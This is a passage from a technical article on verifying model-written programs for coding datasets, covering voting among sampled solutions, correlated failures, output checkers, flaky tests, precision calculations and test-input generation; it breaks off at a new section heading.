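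The test inputs also have to expose mistakes in the programs. When Ma and colleagues chose among 64 candidate programs by vote on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 official test inputs worked much better than 64 random ones. On easy inputs, wrong programs give the right outputs and are grouped with the correct programs. The expected outputs are then right, but mutual verification accepts the wrong programs too.

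The biggest assumption is that programs fail independently. Engineers once relied on the same assumption for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities, who worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

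The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If program i fails on a random test with probability pᵢ, and failures are independent, the probability that at least two programs fail on the same test is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the probability that none fails, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

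About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a line. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Attending the same university didn't explain them either, since all the shared faults the researchers had examined involved students from both universities. Perhaps some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or perhaps the 200 tests had already removed the mistakes more particular to individual programs, leaving the subtle ones that people tend to share.

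A result from one program of a few hundred lines may not carry over to contest problems. Also, a vote produces a wrong label only if the wrong outputs match, but the count includes every test on which two programs failed, even if their outputs differed. They could differ because each program returned 241 yes-or-no values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages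 for which they could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from calculating the wrong circle. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle containing the points. A few other failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which mattered only in borderline cases.

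Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted a group as failing a test when at least two of its programs failed. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting therefore prevented nearly all of the worst program's failures, but groups still failed when most of their members shared a mistake.

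Solutions sampled from one model have more in common than the students' programs did, and voting results suggest that they share many errors. If each solution were right 85% of the time and errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in 2.7% of cases with five solutions and in about 0.06% with 15. When *X-Coder* went from four solutions to 16, the share of wrong labels fell only from 5.6% to 4.9%. Differences in problem difficulty alone would make solutions fail together, but extra votes help little whatever the reason.

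Mixing solutions from different models works better than using one model. In a separate comparison on 500 problems, four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave 89.9% correct labels, while two from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3 gave 92.6%. Doubling the mixed group to eight solutions added only 0.4 points. Four DeepSeek-R1 solutions had scored 94.4% in the earlier check, so accuracy also depends a lot on the details of the evaluation, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

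Accuracy was lower on the invented problems themselves. People checked 150 of *X-Coder*'s problems and found that 87.3% had correct labels. Of the wrong labels, 94% were empty expected outputs for problems that asked for a function without specifying an input or output format. A program that only defines a function prints nothing, so the solutions presumably all agreed on an empty output. The researchers added a rule that rejects such tests.

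A shared misreading is much harder to catch with a simple rule. Suppose all 16 solutions to the block problem allow an empty block, as the common version of the exercise does. They print 0 for the list −3, −1, −4, and mutual verification records 0 as the expected output with 100% agreement. If only 12 of the 16 make this mistake, they still exceed the 60% threshold, and the pipeline rejects the four correct programs. More samples from the same model would probably repeat the error, and harder inputs would only produce more wrong labels. Someone has to check the problem statement, which specifies one or more numbers. If a model generated the problem and omitted whether the block may be empty, checking the statement would not settle the answer either.

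## Comparing a program's output with the expected output

Even a test case with the right expected output can lead to a wrong verdict if the pipeline compares outputs badly.

### Ways to compare

The simplest check compares the two outputs character by character, but it rejects a correct program that prints an extra space at the end of a line. A common remedy is to split both outputs at spaces and line breaks and compare the pieces in order. This works unless spacing is part of the answer, as in a problem that asks for a triangle of stars.

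Decimal numbers need a tolerance for rounding. Wang and colleagues provide ready-made comparisons with tolerances of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. With tolerance ε, an output x is close enough to the expected value y if

|x − y| ≤ ε or |x − y| ≤ ε|y|.

The second condition accommodates large numbers, but it can also accept wrong whole-number answers. If the expected sum is 5,000,000 and ε is 10⁻⁶, any answer within 5 of it passes. Whole numbers therefore need an exact comparison. Wang and colleagues have one for integers of up to 64 bits and another for larger integers. They also have a comparison for yes/no answers that ignores case.

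Some problems ask for several items in any order, so the pipeline can sort the program's output and the expected output before comparing them. Turning both into sets also removes the order, but it removes duplicates too, so 2, 2, 3 would match 2, 3.

The remaining problems need a checker, because storing every right answer is rarely practical. For example, a topological sort of 20 points with no arrows between them has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ valid orders. In He and colleagues' HardTests dataset, 25.4% of the problems need a special comparison function, including those whose answers are unordered sets. Wang and colleagues estimate that a similar share of Codeforces problems have several right answers.

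### A checker for the block problem

Suppose the block problem asks for the positions of the first and last numbers of a block with the largest sum, and accepts any such block if there is a tie. For the list 1, −1, 1, the largest sum is 1, and the right answers are `1 1`, `3 3` and `1 3`. If the reference solution prints `1 3`, the rules give these results:

| Candidate prints | Exact text | Spacing ignored | Order ignored too | Checker |
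|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1 3` | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| `1 3` and a trailing space | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| `3 3` | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| `3 1` | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| `1 2` | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Only the checker gets every row right. Ignoring the order even lets through `3 1`, which puts the end of the block before its start. The checker has to do the following:

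1. Read the candidate's output and reject it unless it consists of exactly two whole numbers, l and r.
2. Reject it unless 1 ≤ l ≤ r ≤ n. A Python checker without this step might treat position 0 as the last number in the list, because Python counts negative indices from the end.
3. Add up the numbers in the input from position l to position r.
4. Add up the numbers in the reference's block in the same way.
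5. Accept the output if the sums are equal and reject it if the candidate's sum is smaller. If the candidate's sum is larger, the reference is wrong, and the pipeline should withdraw the test.

The checker needs the input as well as the program's output and the expected output, because `3 3` and `1 3` are both correct only for certain input lists. The comparison functions of He and colleagues therefore take all three.

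A checker that Wang and colleagues print in full also tries to detect a faulty reference. In its problem, a program has to pave squares of a garden to connect certain important squares while destroying as few flowers as possible. The checker counts the flowers on the paved squares and reports a judging error if the total is lower than the reference's. However, it does this before testing whether the paving covers and connects the important squares, so it wrongly reports a judging error when a program paves nothing and reports zero destroyed flowers. The block checker avoids this by confirming that the output describes a real block before it compares any sums.

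### Checkers written by models

In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, a model reads the problem statement and decides whether the problem can have more than one correct answer. If it can, the model writes a checker; otherwise, it picks one of the ready-made comparisons. The pipeline then tests the checker, as it does validators, on the samples from the problem statement, using each sample output as both the candidate's output and the expected output.

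In most of the mistakes that Wang and colleagues saw, the checker rejected a right answer, and this test misses many of those mistakes. A checker that only compares the two texts will pass because the texts are identical, and a checker that accepts everything will also pass.

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for both kinds of mistake by having a model try to write a wrong output that the checker accepts and a right output that it rejects. Each time the model succeeds, the checker is rewritten using the new example, and the process ends after a set number of consecutive failures. Because the model could be mistaken about which outputs are right, it uses only small inputs and writes out its reasoning, and a second model reviews the result. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of problems, mainly hard ones where checking an answer requires a difficult algorithm.

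On 1,000 problems with special judging rules, these revised checkers raised the TPR of the CodeContests+ tests from 95.5% to 96.6% and their TNR from 82.1% to 84.0%. Both rates can rise because the revision corrects checkers that were too lenient as well as those that were too strict.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeContests-O* that replacing text comparison with a checker raised TPR on every dataset they compared but slightly lowered TNR. The finished CodeContests-O tests, which come with checkers, have a TPR of 89.4% and a TNR of 90.9%.

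The small loss in TNR is expected, because text comparison rejects some wrong programs by luck. Suppose a program for the position problem is wrong only on all-negative lists, and it prints `3 3` for the list 1, −1, 1. Text comparison rejects the program for this output, even though the output is correct. The checker accepts it, so the suite now needs an all-negative list to catch the real fault. Keeping text comparison would preserve the higher TNR, but it would also reject correct programs that print `3 3`.

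### Other reasons why correct programs fail

Programming languages can print the same correct answer as different text. If a program stores a block's sum of one million as a floating-point number, Python prints `1000000.0`, while C++ prints `1e+06` by default. A numerical comparison treats these as equal.

The test environment can also affect the result. A deeply recursive program may work on the contest site but crash on a machine that reserves less stack memory. Shi and colleagues copied the Codeforces compiler settings, including a 256-megabyte stack, to avoid false crashes and timeouts.

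Old submissions often fail before they reach any generated test. Cai and colleagues discarded human submissions that did not compile or run, and supposedly correct ones that failed a problem's public tests. This left an average of 309 correct submissions per problem, compared with 373 in CodeContests+, which covers almost the same set of problems. About one in six programs that a contest site had accepted therefore failed in the new environment, at least under the output comparison Cai and colleagues used.

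A correct program can exceed the time limit when the machine is busy. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every test adds another chance of failure. If a delay pushes a correct program over the limit once in 1,000 runs, it will fail a suite of 100 such tests about 10% of the time. The risk is concentrated in large tests, where the program's normal running time is close to the limit. By contrast, a program that usually takes a tenth of a second can run 20 times slower and still meet a limit of more than two seconds.

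A program's output can also change from one run to the next. A Python program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time, because Python normally changes the set's internal order whenever a program starts. If the problem accepts any order, the program is correct and the comparison should ignore the order. If the problem requires alphabetical order, the program is wrong but will sometimes pass, especially when the set is small.

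### Repeated runs and fixed seeds

The clearest evidence of instability in a training pipeline comes from running times. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines also handling the training, where the programs competed with other work for processor time. They ranked each program's speed against a fixed set of human solutions. The ranking moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, enough to take a program from the fastest third to the slowest third.

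Most of this instability was avoidable. Chambon and colleagues moved the runs to a separate group of machines that isolates each program, and corrected for gradual changes in the machines' speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings of the same programs from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Wang and colleagues similarly reserve two processor cores for each run.

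The 41.2-point shift is weak evidence of how often a pass turns into a failure. A program that runs well within the time limit passes wherever it ranks on speed, so ordinary correctness tests should be much more stable than the rankings. The shift is more worrying for pipelines that set tight time limits or reward speed.

Rerunning a program that timed out helps show whether a random delay was the cause. If random delays make one run in 1,000 time out, the chance of three timeouts in a row is one in a billion, assuming the delays are unrelated. But a machine that is overloaded for a minute could slow all three runs, so it is safer to repeat the test later or on another machine.

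A pipeline should retry a program after a timeout, but treat a single wrong output as a failure. A program that prints the right answer half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, but only a 12.5% chance of succeeding every time. A pipeline that requires only one correct run out of three would therefore accept many such programs.

A random number generator produces the same sequence each time it starts from the same value, called the seed. Wang and colleagues calculate the seed from the command that runs the input generator, so the same command produces the same test input on any machine. The pipeline therefore runs two candidate programs on the same tests, even if it runs them weeks apart.

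Fixing the seed inside a candidate program is less useful. If the program gives a wrong answer for one seed in ten, a fixed seed makes it either pass every time or fail every time, without making the program more reliable. The pipeline has to try several seeds to find such a fault. Fixing the seed also doesn't make the output repeatable if it depends on the clock or on uninitialized memory.

### Test suites that reject nearly every correct program

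Wang and colleagues measured these faults in a large dataset, using 10,166 problems from CodeContests and up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each, 1.72 million submissions in total. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the original tests had a TPR of at most 0.1, so they rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The TNR on the same problems was at least 0.9, but this is weak evidence of good tests, since a suite that rejects every submission has a TNR of 1.

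They give two main causes, invalid test inputs and missing checkers for problems with several right answers, but don't say how many problems each affected. If about a quarter of the problems have several right answers, as on Codeforces, missing checkers could explain at most about 2,500 of the 4,000. Invalid inputs most likely explain the remaining 1,500 or more.

Such tests could survive AlphaCode's consensus filter of 30 correct solutions because a suite can reject most correct programs even if each test rejects very few. The filter should nearly always have removed any single test that most correct programs failed. Suppose instead that each test rejects 2.3% of correct programs, and failures on different tests are unrelated. About half of these tests would get through the filter, because 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. With 101 tests per problem, the average in CodeContests, fewer than 10% of correct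 programs would pass them all. Real failures tend to affect the same programs, so this only illustrates how small faults can add up. The dataset also contains tests from the contest sites, which did not go through the filter.

Other measurements of the CodeContests tests are much more favourable. He and colleagues found a TPR of 86% on human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. Cai and colleagues got 85.2% on human submissions to nearly all of the dataset's problems. Shi and colleagues reported 99.0% on 1,000 problems with ordinary comparison and 84.7% on 1,000 with special judging rules. These averages are hard to reconcile with the earlier result. If more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 0.1, the average over all of them cannot exceed about 65%, even if every other suite accepts all correct programs.

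Differences in method explain much of the gap. Shi and colleagues first removed the invalid inputs, which made up about 29% of the tests, and used their revised checkers where a problem needed one. These steps dealt with both causes that Wang and colleagues had named. Shi and colleagues also tested only C++ programs, which are less likely than Python programs to run out of time, and copied the contest site's compiler settings.

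Cai and colleagues had already discarded the accepted submissions that failed to run or failed the public tests. By a rough estimate, the TPR would have been 71% instead of 85.2% if those programs had stayed in the sample and counted as failures. That would resolve most of the conflict with the 65% ceiling.

The 84.7% for problems with special judging rules is harder to explain, because invalid inputs and bad checkers should no longer have been a factor. With the same checkers, the CodeContests+ tests reached 96.6%. Faulty expected outputs could be partly responsible, since many checkers rely on them. The block checker, for example, compares the candidate's sum with the reference's. Shi and colleagues don't investigate this, and each of these comparisons changes more than one condition at once, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

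The HardTests suites show a similar spread. Their TPR on human submissions was 93% when measured by He and colleagues and 68% when measured by Cai and colleagues, while Shi and colleagues found 98.3% with ordinary comparison and 86.6% with special judging rules. TPR therefore depends on the judging set-up and the choice of programs as well as the tests. A developer who downloads a dataset should measure the TPR again by running known correct programs in the training environment.

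### Comparison that accepts too much

Lenient comparison is harder to notice, because a wrong program that passes looks like a correct one. One of the checkers that Shi and colleagues revised was for a Codeforces problem about splitting a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. The original checker deleted all spaces from the output and then split it at the hyphens. For the number 1234, it would accept `12-34-`, because it ignored an empty group at the end, and `1 2-34`, although the answer may contain only digits and hyphens. The revised version checks every character.

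Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, deliberately built a lenient judge and repaired it step by step. The tasks were small Python functions, such as reversing a string or counting vowels, and all 100 candidate programs were wrong. The original judge accepted a program if it printed the expected text, even if the function returned something else, and it passed 55 of the 100. Requiring the function to return the exact value reduced this to 26. Adding hidden tests reduced it to zero, so two further checks, on function names and running time, had no programs left to reject.

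Only the drop from 55 to 26 came from better comparison. The remaining 26 programs gave the right results on the visible tests, so no comparison rule could have caught them without more inputs. The proportions also depend on which faults Ray put into the programs, so they are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes.

In a similar experiment with answers to arithmetic problems, the judge still accepted 28 of 120 wrong answers after Ray fixed how it located the final answer. It rejected all 28 once it parsed numbers more strictly and used a tighter tolerance.

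The main code experiment included only wrong programs, so it could not show whether the stricter judge also rejected correct ones. A judge that rejected everything would have reached 0% too. In a separate test by Ray, the strict judge accepted all four correct programs and rejected all 16 wrong ones. Four correct programs are too few to rule out the kinds of false negatives that made thousands of CodeContests problems unusable, and Ray warns that an overly strict judge can reject valid work.

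## Wrong programs that pass every test

A wrong program passes if no test contains an input on which it fails, even when every expected output is right and the outputs are compared fairly. The number of such programs that reach the training data depends as much on the model that writes them as on the tests.

### Two false-positive rates

Papers use "false-positive rate" to mean either the share of wrong programs that pass (1 − TNR) or the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 − precision). The first is easier to measure because contest sites have many submissions that they have already rejected. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, rejected every wrong program in its collection. When Chambon and colleagues added generated tests, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, averaged over 257 problems.

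Someone building a training set needs to know the precision, because only the programs that pass go into the set. Calculating it from the TPR and TNR requires a third number, p, the share of candidates that are correct. A share p·TPR of all candidates is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) is wrong and passes. Together they make up everything that passes, so

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

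Suppose a suite with a TPR of 0.95 judges 10,000 programs:

| Share correct (p) | TNR | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 475 | 95 | 83% |

The same suite is least reliable on problems the model rarely solves. If only one candidate in 20 is correct, two out of three programs in the training set are wrong. Raising the TNR to 0.99 would remove most of these wrong programs, while raising the TPR to 1 would only increase precision from 33% to 34%.

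The formula is simpler when written in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / (1 − TNR).

If the tests accept 95% of correct programs, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 9.5 when the true negative rate (TNR, the share of wrong programs the tests reject) is 90%, and by 95 when it is 99%. If one candidate in 20 is correct, the TNR would have to be about 99.7% for 95% of the passing programs to be correct.

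Such a high TNR is hard to confirm. Even if a suite rejects all 100 wrong programs in a random sample, up to about 3% of other wrong programs could still pass, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one candidate in 20 is correct, precision could be as low as 64%, even if every correct program passes. The improvement that Chambon and colleagues measured would raise precision from 39% to 71% under the same assumptions.

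### Why more samples don't help

A developer who gets few passing programs for a hard problem can sample more. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out what this achieves when the developer picks one of the passing programs at random. If a share s of the model's programs for the problem pass and the model makes N attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

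With the suite that gave 33% precision, the chance that a single attempt passes, s, is about 14%. If one passing program is kept, the chance of ending up with a correct program is about 5% with one attempt and 26% with ten, and it never exceeds 33%, because extra attempts make it more likely that some program passes but not that a passing program is correct.

The share of correct programs in the training set also depends on how the developer selects programs across problems. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the rest, and the tests pass 95% of correct programs (TPR) and reject 90% of wrong ones (TNR) on both halves. If the developer keeps every program that passes, 78% of the training set is correct, because most of the passing programs come from the easier problems. If the developer keeps one passing program per problem, the harder problems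 get equal weight and only 62% of the training set is correct.

### Mistakes of weak and strong models

The TNR depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes as well as on the tests, although the calculations so far treat it as a fixed property of the tests. Two analyses of much the same data show this dependence, though they seem to contradict each other at first.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) compared models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They filtered the programs with the benchmarks' original tests and used the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites to determine which were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some of the weaker models, a program that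 had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o.

For each model, Iyengar calculated what share of the programs that failed the larger suites had passed the original tests. On HumanEval, the share rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The ranking of the 17 models by this share almost matched their ranking by accuracy. The pattern was the same on MBPP.

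Both results can hold because a strong model makes fewer but subtler mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and every correct program passes. Out of 10,000 programs, the weak model writes 1,000 correct ones and about 135 wrong ones that pass, for a precision of 88%. The strong model writes 8,500 correct ones and 465 wrong ones that pass, for a precision of 95%. The strong model's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often, but it writes only 1,500 of them, compared with the weak model's 9,000.

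One of the passing programs that Stroebl and colleagues inspected had a subtle mistake. It was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

Part of GPT-4o's 31% may come from disputed verdicts rather than real mistakes. According to Stroebl and colleagues, many HumanEval tasks don't specify what should happen in edge cases. Some programs failed the larger suite only because they raised an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list. If a model makes few real mistakes, such cases make up a larger share of its "wrong" programs. The harness can also be at fault. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks because every program that passed the original tests, from any model, failed the larger suite.

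But disputed cases are unlikely to explain a 20-fold difference. A developer who switches to a stronger model should measure the true negative rate (TNR) again, because the old figure may no longer apply.

### AlphaCode's hand check

In the best-known early measurement, from 2022, Li and colleagues used four sets of problems and tests, including one from APPS, an older collection of coding problems. For each set, they randomly chose 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had "solved", meaning that at least one of its programs had passed. They then examined one passing program per problem by hand.

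| Dataset | Tests per problem | Attempts per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests before added tests and filtering | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests after added tests and filtering | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

These percentages measure 1 − precision, with one program per problem, and they depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a problem is too hard for the model and its tests let through one wrong program in 100,000, the chance that any program passes in 200 attempts is 0.2%. In a million attempts, about ten programs pass, and the problem counts as solved although the model never solved it. Stroebl and colleagues observed the same effect on a smaller scale. When they sampled until a program passed, the share of wrong programs among those that passed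 grew with the number of attempts allowed, because the easy tasks needed only a few attempts and the later attempts went to the hard ones.

The 62% therefore overstates the rate for a pipeline with 16 attempts per problem and the same model and tests. For the same reason, 4% after a million attempts is a strong result, and Li and colleagues note that the other two datasets had the advantage of fewer attempts and easier problems.

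The 4% is two programs out of 50, however, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Besides adding tests, Li and colleagues also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output. On a problem where every answer is YES, a program that always prints YES would pass. The hand check cannot separate the effect of the new tests from the effect of dropping these problems.

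The 4% comes from the validation problems, which Li and colleagues set aside for evaluating models. These problems have an average of 190 generated tests each, compared with 79 for the training problems. They also dropped poorly tested problems only from the validation and test sets. Pipelines reuse the training set, and its tests probably let through more wrong programs.

### Precision by difficulty

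He and colleagues made a more detailed measurement in 2025, with far fewer attempts per problem. They compared their own HardTests suites with those of CodeContests and TACO, another large collection of coding problems. GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, 653 from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. A separate sample contained ten human submissions to each of 800 Codeforces problems. A program that exceeded the official time limit counted as wrong.

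He and colleagues used official tests to get the true verdicts for all the AtCoder programs. They submitted only a sample of the model-written programs to Codeforces, 5% of those on which the three test suites agreed and 50% of those on which the suites disagreed. The human submissions already had official verdicts.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, precision fell steeply as the problems got harder:

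| Tests | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| CodeContests | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% |
| HardTests | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |

On the easiest problems, all three suites were good enough. On the hardest, about nine out of ten programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. The formula predicts that the share of passing programs that are correct will fall on hard problems, because the model writes fewer correct programs for them. Mistakes on hard problems may also be harder to catch, and the table does not separate the two causes.

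The next table covers only the hardest problems and compares programs from different sources. It gives precision first, then TPR in brackets:

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 17.8% (90.0%) | 10.8% (100%) | 55.9% (95.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 34.1% (84.5%) | 24.1% (98.6%) | 59.7% (93.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% (74.8%) | 57.7% (91.6%) | 82.4% (96.4%) |
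| People | 62.2% (73.8%) | 56.8% (79.9%) | 64.2% (89.4%) |

Stronger models had higher precision with every test suite, and the choice of suite mattered most for the weakest model. Switching from CodeContests to HardTests raised precision by 45 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 25 points for GPT-4o. HardTests had a high TPR on these problems, but at level 3 it rejected about a quarter of the smallest model's correct programs.

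Most of the gain came from generated inputs. With only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, precision for the 7-billion-parameter model on the hardest problems was 8.0%. Adding inputs from ordinary generators raised it to 47.7%, and adding inputs aimed at likely mistakes raised it to the final 55.9%.

### How firm the HardTests figures are

The 10.8%, 17.8% and 55.9% rest on very few correct programs. On AtCoder, where every program has an official verdict, the published percentages for the hardest problems fit a total of just 15 correct programs from the 7-billion-parameter model:

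| Tests | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 13 | 37 | 26.0% |
| CodeContests method | 15 | 95 | 13.6% |
| HardTests | 14 | 10 | 58.3% |

CodeContests contains very few AtCoder problems, so He and colleagues recreated its tests with the published mutation method. HardTests let through about a tenth as many wrong programs as these tests did. That comparison doesn't depend on how many candidates were correct, because all the suites judged the same programs. But with only 15 correct programs, letting through even ten wrong ones brings precision down to 58%. If the model had written 1,000 wrong programs for these problems, the TNR of HardTests would be 99%. The exact percentages are uncertain, especially since several of the ten programs written for the same problem may share a mistake.

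For Codeforces, He and colleagues submitted programs ten times as often where the suites conflicted, and they don't explain how they corrected for this. Without a correction, precision would probably look too low for all three suites, because the programs that pass all three are the most likely to be correct and were submitted less often. The suites rank in the same order on AtCoder, so the ranking doesn't depend on this uneven sampling.

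Official verdicts can also be wrong. In the AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues, tests from a single coding agent exposed faulty accepted submissions on 74 of 106 problems. If HardTests correctly rejects such a submission, the comparison counts a false negative, which penalises the suite for catching a bug that the official tests missed.

The human submissions are the main exception to HardTests' advantage. Averaged over the four levels, TACO had a precision of 81.5% on them and HardTests 79.1%. But TACO's TPR was only 80.8%, compared with 93.0% for HardTests. TACO has no checkers for problems with several right answers, so it rejects many correct programs and probably some wrong ones by chance.

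Wrong human programs may also be harder to catch because people often test their code before submitting it, which removes the obvious mistakes. He et al. point to slow programs, which the large inputs in their tests are good at catching. Slow programs made up 30.0% of the wrong programs from models but only 14.9% of those from people.

### Where the wrong programs get through

A later paper, *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used different tests and also found that programs that passed were wrong more often on harder problems. It submitted to the practice site LeetCode model-written programs that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used coding benchmark. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

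They also measured how often a test suite rejects every known wrong program for a problem. Their best method rejected 90.6% of wrong human submissions on average, but it rejected all of them on only 32.6% of the problems. Each problem had about 41 wrong submissions. If each submission had the same independent 9.4% chance of passing, the suites would have rejected all of them on only about 2% of the problems, so the misses must be concentrated on some of the problems.

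Chambon and colleagues found a similar concentration. More than 5% of wrong programs passed on 81 of their 257 problems before they added tests, and on 27 afterwards. On each of these problems, the model can produce many wrong programs that pass, often with the same mistake. An average TNR hides such problems, so a developer should measure the TNR for each problem and repair or drop the worst test suites.

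## Building tests that catch wrong programs

The faulty block program fails only if every number in the list is negative. If a generator makes lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as not, about one list in 1,024 exposes the bug. A suite of 200 such lists has only an 18% chance of catching it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 lists. A single test using the one-number list [−1] would catch it.

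### Why more random tests stop helping

Random inputs can be even worse at exposing slow programs. He and colleagues give the example of a problem about a tree, a branching network that grows from a single root. The program must add up the distances from every node to the root, and a naive solution walks each path separately. If a generator attaches each new node to a random earlier one, the average path in a tree of 100,000 nodes has only about 11 steps, so the naive program finishes after about a million steps. It would need about five billion if the nodes formed a single chain, but a random generator practically never produces one.

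Ma and colleagues, the group that resubmitted passing programs to LeetCode, offer a formula for why more tests of the same kind stop helping. Let p be the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, and let ρ be the average correlation between tests. If ρ is 0, the tests catch programs independently of each other, and if it is 1, they all catch the same ones. A suite of n tests is then worth about m independent tests, where

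m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and it catches a share of about 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ of wrong programs. However large n becomes, m never exceeds 1/ρ. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, 100 tests are worth about 17 independent ones and catch 83% of wrong programs. A thousand tests catch 87%, and the limit is 88%. Without any correlation, the first 100 tests would have caught practically everything.

The formula is an approximation borrowed from survey sampling, and it fits a collection of wrong programs better than a single one. For a single program, independent random inputs will eventually expose the bug if the generator can produce a failing input. The correlation arises because some programs fail on many inputs and others on almost none, so extra tests mostly catch programs already caught. On AtCoder problems, 100 random inputs caught 82.9% of wrong human submissions, and the share caught had leveled off well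 before the 100th input.

### Ways of making inputs

Mutation changes existing inputs at random. It requires no understanding of the problem, so it is easy to apply to thousands of problems. It catches mistakes that show up close to the starting inputs, but starting from the list 2, −5, 4, −1, 3, it would have to turn all three positive numbers negative to expose the block bug. It also can't easily turn a list of five numbers into a list of 100,000.

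A language model can write test inputs directly. After reading the problem statement, it may well include a list of only negative numbers, such as −3, −1, −4, so this method is good at covering small special cases. But slow programs tend to pass, because a model can't write out a graph with a million nodes, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The sizes of randomly generated inputs affect which bugs the tests catch. For example, some programs fail only on lists where every number is negative. If the generator picks the list length evenly between 1 and 100,000, only one list in 10,000 has ten numbers or fewer, and the longer lists are practically never all negative. If the generator sometimes makes lists of one number, half of those expose the bug. Long lists catch slow programs and sums that overflow.

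Random inputs also make poor tests when one answer is much rarer than the others. Suppose a program has to decide whether a string is a palindrome. A string of 20 random letters has about a one in 140 trillion chance of being one, so in practice the correct answer to every random test is NO, and a program that always prints NO passes. He et al. have a model list the possible categories of output and write a separate input generator for each, then run each generator ten times.

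Their most specialised generators target faulty programs that the model imagines. The model first describes several flawed solutions, such as one that tries every possibility or ignores a special case. It then works out which inputs would make each one fail or run out of time, and writes a generator for those inputs. For the block problem, imagining a program that starts `best` at 0 would lead the model to generate lists of only negative numbers. This method depends on the model anticipating the mistake.

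A pipeline can avoid that guesswork for small inputs by trying all of them. For example, there are only 120 lists of one to four numbers in which each number is −1, 0 or 1, including the one-item list [−1]. *AutoCode* combines exhaustive small inputs with random inputs, extreme inputs, and inputs designed to make inefficient programs run slowly.

### A generator with settings

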